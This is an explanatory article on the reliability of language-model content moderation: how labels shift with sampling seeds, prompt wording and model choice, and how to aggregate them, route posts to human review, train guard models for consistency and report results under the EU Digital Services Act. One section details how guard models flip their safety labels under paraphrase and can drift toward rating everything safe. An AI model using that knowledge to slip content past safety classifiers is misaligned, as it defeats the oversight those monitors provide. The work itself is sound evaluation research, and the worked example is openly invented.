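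If the post is benign, greedy decoding is worse than a random draw for the person who wrote it. A random draw would clear the post 40% of the time, but greedy decoding flags it on every run, including the run after an appeal if the same model handles appeals. Out of 100 benign posts like this one, single draws wrongly flag about 60, majority votes over five draws flag about 68, and greedy decoding flags all 100.

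Greedy decoding is still the better choice on average if the more probable label is usually correct. Suppose 60% of the posts with a 0.60 chance of being flagged are harmful. Greedy decoding then labels 60% of them correctly, a majority vote of five draws 54%, and a single draw 52%.

Greedy decoding does not reduce the effect of prompt wording, and for borderline posts it makes the effect larger. If rewording the prompt lowers a post's chance of a flag from 0.60 to 0.35, sampling flags the post 25 percentage points less often, while greedy decoding goes from always flagging it to never flagging it.

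### Combining several wordings

The operator can make labels depend less on wording by running each post under several equivalent instructions and combining the results. Suppose a post's margin is normally distributed across wordings, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. One wording picked at random then gives a negative margin, and therefore the less common label, 31% of the time. Averaging the margins of five wordings reduces the standard deviation to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the chance of a negative result to 13%.

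Voting uses only the labels and discards the probabilities behind them. If the model gives a post a 0.55 probability of a flag under three wordings and 0.05 under two, the greedy vote is 3–2 for "flag", but the average probability is 0.35. An operator with access to the probabilities should usually average them, because averaging gives clear answers more weight than near ties.

The evidence that voting over reworded prompts steadies labels comes from tasks other than moderation. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that such voting raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement on the TREC tasks from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9. It also warns that voting may not make the labels more correct and can reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently.

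*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ways of combining the scores that a model gives under paraphrased prompts. On three datasets, average scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55 with human scores, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score. Accepting a score only when more than half the prompts agreed on it gave the highest correlations, 0.55 to 0.63, but this rule has an advantage because it excludes items on which the prompts disagree. When the researchers used averages for the excluded items, the correlation fell below that of averaging for every item on two of the three datasets.

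A platform can't leave out a post when the wordings disagree, but it can send the post to a person. Two labels and five wordings always produce a majority, so accepting the model's label should require more than that, for example agreement among four of the five wordings. Full aggregation in that study takes five times as many model calls as a single prompt. An operator can save calls by running the extra wordings only on posts where the first prompt gives a margin near zero, but this misses posts that the first wording flags confidently and the others would clear.

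#### Ten questions about hate speech

To label hate speech, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct each post with ten prompt variants. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "0" without sampling, then averaged the ten probabilities of "1". This score had an AUC of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95 on three datasets. They give no result for Llama with a single prompt, so it is unclear how much averaging helped.

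The ten variants aren't all paraphrases of one another. One asks about insults directed at someone's sexual orientation, another about threats, and another about coded language, so the answer for a racist insult should be "no" under some of them. The last two differ only in using "contain" or "include". The average therefore combines results for several definitions of hate speech as well as several wordings of the same definition.

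Shubeli and colleagues also checked the posts with an average score of at least 0.85 for either answer, which requires at least eight of the ten variants to favour the same answer. The label was still wrong for 7%, 24% and 35% of these posts, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the 35% error rate, 99% of the errors were false alarms. Under many of the questions, language that is merely offensive counts, which is a broader standard than the dataset's and could explain errors that all the prompts share.

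*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* makes the general point.

This 2026 paper warns that "raters" made up of a model and a prompt can share errors, and averaging shrinks only the errors that differ between them. In the extreme case, every wording flags every post, and so does any vote among them. OLMo-1B, the weakest model that Shubeli and colleagues tried, ranked posts from the ToxiGen dataset worse than chance under each of the ten prompts, and its averaged score had an AUC of 0.36.

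#### Learned combinations and panels of models

A combination rule can also be trained on labelled posts. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) ran Llama and Qwen models with four prompts, three of which asked for the viewpoint of a particular demographic group. They gave majority voting an unfair advantage by choosing the best subset of prompts on the test data. Even then, majority voting was no better than one of the single prompts for two models and for three of the eight groups.

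A small classifier trained on the four answers did best overall. Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier amounts to a table that assigns a label to each pattern. It can learn to ignore a prompt that flags everything. But if all four prompts flag everything, only one pattern occurs, and the classifier gives every post the same label.

Different models may share fewer errors than different prompts for one model. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, a vote among three models generally agreed with human labels better than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families. Using five models instead of three slightly lowered agreement.

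Shubeli and colleagues used their averaged labels to train BERT, a much smaller model that classifies text without a prompt or random draws. Its mean AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Llama. The operator runs the ten prompts only on the training posts, and BERT then labels posts in the live system. But BERT inherits Llama's mistakes and needs retraining for each new policy.

### Choosing posts for human review

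People can correct errors that voting would miss, provided the mislabeled posts are sent to them. Hu ranked the benchmark items by each model's confidence, set aside those with the lowest confidence for review, and measured the error rate on the rest.

The table also gives the area under the risk–coverage curve. This is roughly the error rate among the most confident items, averaged over every share of items that could be left to the model, from almost none to all. Lower is better, and a random ranking would give an area about equal to the error rate without review.

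| Model | Error rate, no review | Error rate on the rest, 20% reviewed | Same, 50% reviewed | Risk measure, token probability | Risk measure, stated confidence | Risk measure, agreement of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
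| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

For Gemma-2-9B, the half of the items with the less confident labels contained about three quarters of the errors. Human review helps much less when a model strongly favours one label. Even after half of the items had gone to people, a third of Llama-3.1-8B's remaining labels were wrong, because the model was confident about many of its false alarms.

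#### Flips as a warning of error

For all six models, agreement among five sampled answers was worse than token probability at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. It was also little better than a random ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement scored 0.190, compared with about 0.205 for a random ranking and 0.096 for token probability (lower is better).

Overconfidence probably explains most of this. The temperature that best corrected Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities was 8.1. At T = 1, a post with a margin of 8.1 has a 0.9997 chance of being flagged, so five answers will almost certainly agree. Dividing the margin by 8.1 gives 1, which corresponds to a 0.73 chance that the post is harmful. About a quarter of such flags are wrong, and repeated runs don't reveal the errors. The token probability is also far too high, but it still ranks this post below one with a margin of 16. Five answers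 can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so most posts are tied.

A flip between seeds is a reasonable sign that a post is borderline, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the label is right. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), models judged three times whether claims in hateful messages were worth fact-checking, and fewer than 3% of cases needed a person because the labels were unstable. That is little work for reviewers, but if a model is wrong on 15% of posts, reviewing 3% of all posts can remove at most a fifth of its errors.

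Hu tested repeated answers to one prompt, so label flips between wordings may be a better warning. But Shubeli and colleagues found confident errors under ten prompts, which suggests that checking for them would still miss many errors.

#### Disagreement between models

*Jagged Judges* compares three ways of predicting which verdicts would change when a user pushed back. The best predictor was majority strength, the number of models in a panel of nine that gave the most common verdict before any pushback. Its absolute correlation with later changes averaged 0.59, compared with 0.42 for one model's consistency over repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency when two arguments swapped places. In all 84 combinations of task, scale and type of pressure, verdicts changed more when the majority was weaker.

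This evidence concerns which verdicts change under pressure, mostly on items chosen for being hard, whereas Hu tested which labels are wrong, and nine models can agree on a wrong label. Shubeli and colleagues link disagreement to errors more directly. Llama's label was wrong for 40% of the posts on which BERT and Llama disagreed most, compared with 26% of randomly picked posts. An operator who already runs two different models can therefore use their disagreements to choose posts for review at little extra cost.

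Asking the model to reconsider is a poor substitute for a second opinion. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the verdicts that changed under scripted challenges moved away from the reference label, and the share was 70% when another language model tried to persuade the model.

### When a review is worth its cost

If a label has probability s of being correct, the expected loss from leaving it unreviewed is (1 − s) times the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile when this expected loss exceeds the cost of the review. If the loss from an error is ten times the cost of a review, people should review every post whose label has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

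The difficulty is estimating s. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict whether a moderation label is right. Its inputs are the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and two answers besides yes and no. One means the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a transcript is missing, and the other means the policy doesn't settle the case.

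The extra answers help decide where to send a post. One with missing context can go to a senior reviewer, while one that reveals a gap in the policy should go to whoever writes the policy. Clarifying the policy might also stop some labels from changing with the prompt's wording, since a model has no rule to apply to cases the policy doesn't cover.

On a text dataset, the trained predictor sent 148 of GPT-4o mini's roughly 900 labels to people, while the best simple rule, based on the gap between the two highest probabilities, sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report that the predictor cut the expected cost from $132 to $38. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost again.

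In the published figures, trusting every label costs $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 each, and a review costs about 0.64 times as much, or $0.54. The 148 reviews alone would therefore cost about $80, more than twice the reported total. Solving the formula for the number of caught errors gives about 100 for the predictor and 103 for the simple rule. With each cost counted once, the totals are about $122 for the predictor, $219 for the simple rule and $127 for no review.

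The predictor is still an improvement, because it found about as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But at these prices a review pays for itself only if the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, so human review saves almost nothing overall. The conclusion would change on a platform where missing a threat is far worse than using a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Bachar and colleagues note that fixed costs are a simplification.

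On a second dataset, of short videos in 12 languages, the predictor reduced the reported cost for most of the GPT and Gemini models but gave no clear benefit for the Qwen and Llama models. The predictor also needs labelled examples of the moderator's right and wrong decisions. Asking the language model to reason before answering raised its confidence without making that confidence more accurate, so the main results exclude reasoning.

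### Training for consistency

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) changed the model itself. They studied guard models, which judge whether another model's response is safe. They paraphrased the responses, so their results are not direct evidence about rewording the instruction.

One guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but only 0.41 to the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Before training, the six models changed their label on at least one paraphrase for 36% to 75% of the responses they had confidently labeled unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those they had confidently labeled safe.

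The training needs no human labels:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of each response and discards those it judges to have a different meaning.
2. The guard model scores every version, and the software computes one target score for the whole set.
3. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.

Using the mean score as the target reduced flip rates the most, but the models drifted towards calling everything safe and lost accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos call this robustness "in a trivial sense". A likely reason is that, at baseline, paraphrases of unsafe responses often scored as safe while paraphrases of safe responses rarely scored as unsafe, so averaging mostly pulled scores towards safe.

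Their preferred target depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are spread roughly evenly, it is the 40th. The table shows the results with this target. A response counts as flipped if any paraphrase gets the other label.

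| Guard model | Flipped, originally unsafe: before → after | Flipped, originally safe: before → after | Accuracy on BeaverTails: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 69% → 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72% → 75% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 80% → 80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 81% → 83% |
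| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48% → 49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 48% → 49% |

Flips became rarer among unsafe responses but more common among safe ones for five of the six models. The total number of flips could therefore rise on a platform where nearly everything is safe. At Llama Guard 3 8B's rates, it would rise if more than about 90% of responses started out as safe.

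The headline reduction of about 58% doesn't show this because it comes from an average over three confidence bands (unsafe, ambiguous and safe) that weights each band equally, however few responses it contains. Rescaling the original models' scores with a fitted temperature can't change any labels, but it lowered the same average from 36% to 21% just by moving responses from one band to another.

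#### Whether the training rewards a constant output

The training objective measures only the distance between scores for versions of the same response. A guard model that gave every response a score of 0.9 would have a distance of zero, a perfect result. The drift under the mean target shows that this is a practical risk. The drift is smaller under the preferred target, and accuracy rose for five models and barely changed for the sixth, so the training generally didn't improve consistency by making the models less accurate. Still, a model can become more consistent and remain inaccurate. ShieldGemma's flip rates on unsafe responses fell by about 40% or more, but its accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing.

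Bad paraphrases are another risk, because the training teaches the model to ignore any difference between the paired sentences. Pinneri and Louizos list "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, though only the second allows authorised visitors. On a standard test of sentence similarity, 64% of the pairs their filter accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 7% of the true paraphrases.

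An operator with access to a model's weights could adapt the method by keeping the post fixed and rewording the policy. The training set would also need examples in which the policy's meaning changes, with the correct labels for each version, because otherwise the model could become perfectly consistent by ignoring the policy.

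## Reporting the result

Others can check a test or a remedy only if the tester describes it well enough to repeat. Most of the details are easy to note during the test but hard to recover afterwards.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the runs | A provider can put a new model behind an old name |
| Full text of every wording | The reader can look for a post that should get different labels under two of them |
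| Who wrote and checked the paraphrases, and when | Dropping paraphrases after seeing the labels would hide flips |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | They control how much of the variation is random sampling |
| Seeds, and whether posts shared them | Shared draws make borderline posts flip together |
| Number format, serving software and batch size | They can change greedy labels near a tie |
| Answer format, parsing rule and number of invalid answers | A default label can create a flip or hide one |
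| Source of the posts and the harmful share | Hard posts flip more often than ordinary traffic |
| False-alarm and miss rates for each wording | Without them, a constant output looks perfectly steady |
| Disagreement between seeds and between wordings, separately | Greedy decoding reduces only the first |
| Intervals | Another sample of posts would give other numbers |
| The label of every post in every run | Readers can calculate measures that the tester left out |

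Naming the author of the paraphrases can matter a lot. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two language models rewrite complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles while keeping every fact. Three systems then chose a remedy for each version. For one of them, Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, 47% of the variation in output between versions of the same complaint came from systematic differences between the two rewriting models. The models reworded the complaints rather than the instructions, but a tester who gets every rewording of an instruction from one model runs a similar risk.

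Hu reports numerical precision well. Qwen2.5-32B ran with a single seed, in 16-bit precision on three benchmarks and in a more compressed form on the other four, so Hu marked its results as indicative and left it out of the main ranking. Hu also published item numbers, labels and model outputs without the texts, because some source datasets restrict copying. A platform can do the same with private posts. Readers can then recalculate every flip rate from the labels, but they can't judge whether a disputed post was borderline.

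### Naming the exact model

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) show how much hate scores can depend on the choice of moderation system. They built more than 1.3 million English sentences, most of them hateful, from templates and sent them to seven systems. Each of 125 target groups, such as Christians or "woke people", appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hate score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

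Each system has its own scale and threshold, so a gap in scores doesn't measure the share of labels that changed. OpenAI's moderation service seemed to flag sentences from a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's from 0.629. But some gaps are too wide for these differences to explain. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 with Mistral's service and 0.000 with GPT-4o. Naming only the company isn't enough, because its systems can score the same sentences differently. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.814 with OpenAI's moderation service and 0.588 with its GPT-4o.

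The study compares different products, so it is only indirect evidence about successive versions of one model. It uses the name "omni-moderation-latest", which may now refer to a different model.

A tester can check for such a change by repeating part of the test at the end. When Priest sent GPT-4o-mini identical texts again on a later day, 97.2% of the decisions matched the earlier ones, and the average remedy was no more or less generous. The relevant baseline is the difference between two ordinary repeats, and for Jev, the scores differed by the same amount between the two dates.

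### A worked example

The following paragraph and table report an invented test of 200 posts with five wordings and five seeds.

> ExampleMod-8B (weights of 3 March 2026) labelled 100 harmful and 100 benign posts from a platform's moderation queue on 12 October 2026. Three trained moderators had supplied the reference labels. The model labelled each post five times with the original instruction and five times with each of four paraphrases, using a different seed for every call. Two policy staff approved the paraphrases before the first run. The 5,000 calls were made in random order at temperature 0.7 and top-p 1, in bfloat16, with batches of up to 32. The appendix gives the software version, the parsing rule and all five prompts. Every answer contained a valid label. Two runs of the same wording disagreed on 2.0% of posts (95% interval 0.8% to 3.2%), and two runs of different wordings disagreed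 on 5.1% (3.3% to 7.1%). Changing the wording therefore added 3.1 percentage points of disagreement (1.7 to 4.7). Over all 25 runs, 14 harmful and 11 benign posts changed label at least once, or 12.5% of the set (8.6% to 17.8%). The intervals account for variation across posts from the same queue but not across other possible wordings. The labels from every run are in the accompanying file.

| Wording | False-alarm rate (95% interval) | Miss rate (95% interval) | Labels that differ between two seeds |
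|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 10% (5–16%) | 6% (2–11%) | 1.0% |
| 2. Synonyms | 18% (11–26%) | 8% (4–13%) | 3.0% |
| 3. Bullet points | 9% (4–15%) | 7% (3–12%) | 1.0% |
| 4. Formal style | 10% (5–16%) | 18% (11–26%) | 2.5% |
| 5. Clauses reordered | 11% (6–17%) | 7% (3–12%) | 2.5% |

Under every wording, the model flags at least 82% of harmful posts and at most 18% of benign ones, so it isn't giving every post the same label. The error rates also suggest that somebody should reread wordings 2 and 4, since wording 2 may have accidentally broadened the policy and wording 4 may have narrowed it. Leaving out wording 4 reduces the effect of wording from 3.1 points to 1.6.

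The 5,000 labels support several figures besides the 98% agreement between two runs of the same wording. If the tester had written only "The model was 98% consistent," the sentence would have been true but would have left out the others.

| What "consistent" could mean | Result |
|---|---|
| The most common labels under wordings 1 and 3 agree | 100% |
| Two runs of the same wording agree | 98.0% |
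| Average share of a post's 25 labels that match its most common one | 97.1% |
| Two runs of different wordings agree | 94.9% |
| The post gets the same label in all 25 runs | 87.5% |

A reader of the short version can't tell which of these the tester calculated, or even whether the wording ever changed. The short version also leaves out the model, the temperature and the number of runs. The reader can't tell whether the posts were hard cases or ordinary traffic, on which almost any model would clear almost everything, or whether the labels had anything to do with the content.

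### Reporting only the best wording

A tester might try all five wordings and report only the highest accuracy. In the example, wordings 1 and 3 tie at 92%, while the average over all five is 89.6%. Some of that lead may be real, but some may be luck, because picking the highest score favors wordings that happened to do well on these particular posts.

Suppose five wordings would each label 90% of all posts correctly. In a sample of 200 posts, the measured accuracy of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the wordings' errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 92.5% on average, and the best of 20 such wordings about 94%, although the true accuracy of each is still 90%. Real wordings share many of their errors, which makes the overestimate smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the overestimate for five wordings falls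 from 2.5 points to about 1.2. Someone who wants to show that a model is unreliable and reports only its worst wording will underestimate accuracy for the same reason.

Choosing the wording on one set of posts and testing it on another avoids the inflated score. Priest explored 2,000 complaints, froze the analysis, and ran it once on 1,000 new ones. Testing on new posts gives a fair score for the chosen wording but doesn't show how much the labels would change with a different one. Palla and colleagues therefore repeat Sclar and colleagues' recommendation to report results across a range of plausible prompt formats.

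### Keeping a history of the prompt

A published test describes only one version of a prompt, which staff may later edit. Palla and colleagues propose keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt's structure, formatting and phrasing, with the reason for each. It is based on version control, the software that programmers use to track changes to code. They also propose logging the posts, the parts of the policy in the prompt, and the resulting labels.

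The record would help when a user complains about a wrong decision. The fault may lie in the policy's wording, in how the model applied it, or both, and policy writers, engineers and the model's provider may all have contributed. The record can show that similar errors began after a particular edit, but it can't explain why the edit had that effect.

Palla and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide which edits to record. Documenting every changed comma takes a lot of work, but in their experiment, versions of a policy that seemed to mean the same thing produced different labels, so an edit's size is a poor guide to its effect.

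The operator can reduce this problem by saving the prompt text separately from the explanations of edits. Software can automatically save every version of the prompt, even those that change only punctuation, with almost no extra work. It can also run each new version on a fixed set of a few hundred posts. Staff then need to explain an edit only if it was meant to change the policy, or if it changed more labels than usually change between two runs of the old prompt. The fixed set will miss some effects, particularly in rare categories, but staff can use the saved text to investigate them later. The history should also record changes of model, which can alter labels even when the prompt stays the same.

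### Whether arbitrary labels are a harm in themselves

Much of this reporting is needed only if more than the number of errors matters. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that more does matter, and that a label decided by chance wrongs the author of a post even when the label is correct.

Their evidence comes from classifiers, an older kind of moderator that takes no written instructions. They trained one classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the training seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published one. On 34% of the texts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

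These figures don't directly measure the effect of decoding seeds. They are also flip rates over many models, whereas two randomly chosen versions of the first classifier disagreed on only 8.3% of texts. The test texts were also hard. The published classifier was right on 83% of one dataset but only 58% of another, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who flips a coin, and they draw on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights for three objections:

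- Free expression: a restriction on speech needs a basis in law and has to be necessary. The choice of training seed provides neither.
- Non-discrimination: the coin comes out more often for some groups. Versions of the first classifier conflicted on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts hostile to women or men.
- Fair procedure: people can challenge a decision based on a rule. An author can't discover that an equally accurate model would have left the post up.

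The covenant binds states, not companies, as the researchers acknowledge, so its force here is partly moral and partly depends on what national laws require of platforms. The labels are also more consistent than coin flips would be, since about 86% of the versions agreed with one another on a typical disputed text.

The comparison fits a prompted model better in one respect, because at temperatures above zero, two people who post the same sentence can get different labels by chance. The choice between equivalent wordings is also arbitrary, but it happens once and then applies to everybody.

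#### Small group gaps, larger individual differences

Priest found both fairness problems in the study of complaints, but one was much larger than the other. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies, but on the new complaints the rate of monetary awards never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

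Those percentages look small partly because awards were rare. GPT-4o-mini granted money in 8.6% of cases, and its decisions on two versions differed 3.8% of the time. The chance that it grants money for the first version but not the second is half of that, or 1.9%. So a complainant who received money with one style would not have received it with another about 22% of the time (1.9 ÷ 8.6).

Some rewrites altered facts. Two other models checked them for changes that could affect the remedy, and one flagged 3.3% of the rewrites while the other flagged 11.7%. Removing the flagged rewrites only lowered the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed to 94% of the original. Its decisions did depend on what the complaints said, since adding a documented bank error had a large effect on them.

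Rewriting every complaint in one standard style cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social status by about 90%, but it did not make individual decisions measurably more stable. Priest concludes that an audit should report group gaps and individual instability separately. The same applies to moderation, where a platform could treat every group equally on average and still decide many individual posts arbitrarily.

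#### Replies to the argument

Replacing the model with human moderators would still leave arbitrary decisions, because people disagree too. Gomez and colleagues compared model and human disagreement on datasets with several human labels per text. Their models disagreed more on texts where the annotators had split, but they also conflicted on texts where the annotators had been unanimous, so some of the arbitrariness was new. Human disagreement also differs in kind, because two moderators may read a rule differently and can explain their decisions, whereas a change of seed gives no reason for a different label.

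A second reply is that variation may be tolerable on borderline posts, because reasonable people could choose either label, neither label is very unfair to the poster, and any policy has to draw a line somewhere. This seems right for a single mild joke, but it is less convincing when the label leads to an account suspension or when the borderline posts come mostly from one community.

Both replies depend on which posts flip. The same number of flips is a much more serious finding among posts on which the annotators all agreed than among posts on which they split. A tester whose posts have several human labels should therefore report a separate flip rate for each group.

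### What platforms have to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on their moderation, though most small companies are exempt. Article 15(1)(e), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers automated moderation and calls for "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It does not mention variation between runs or wordings. A platform that used wording 1 from the example could correctly report false alarms of 10% and misses of 6%, and the article would not require it to add that a paraphrase of the same policy missed 18%.

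The error rate depends on which posts and reference labels are used. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law doesn't specify either for measuring accuracy. Accuracy is also misleading when violations are rare, so they argue for precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (1 minus the miss rate).

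Since then, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has introduced compulsory templates, which apply from 1 July 2025. They include a section on "indicators of accuracy" and a written part where providers describe their automated systems and any safeguards. A platform could voluntarily describe a flip test in the written part. Providers must keep the reports public for at least five years, but an old error rate is hard to recheck unless the provider also kept the prompt and model version that produced it.

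The Act also requires platforms to give a reason for each moderation decision, and a public database collects these statements, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains. Each entry covers only the decision the platform made, so it can't show whether a second run would have produced a different one. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* adds that counts of automated actions can't expose mistakes, because finding a mistake takes human judgement. Repeated runs can expose some mistakes without anyone reading the post, because if it gets both labels under the same prompt, at least one of them is wrong.

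Such evidence is most likely to come from independent audits. Zornetta (2026) describes the audits under Article 37 as one of the Act's most important ways of dealing with platform disclosures that outsiders can't verify. An auditor with access to the live prompt and model could run the crossed test directly instead of relying on the platform's own error rate.
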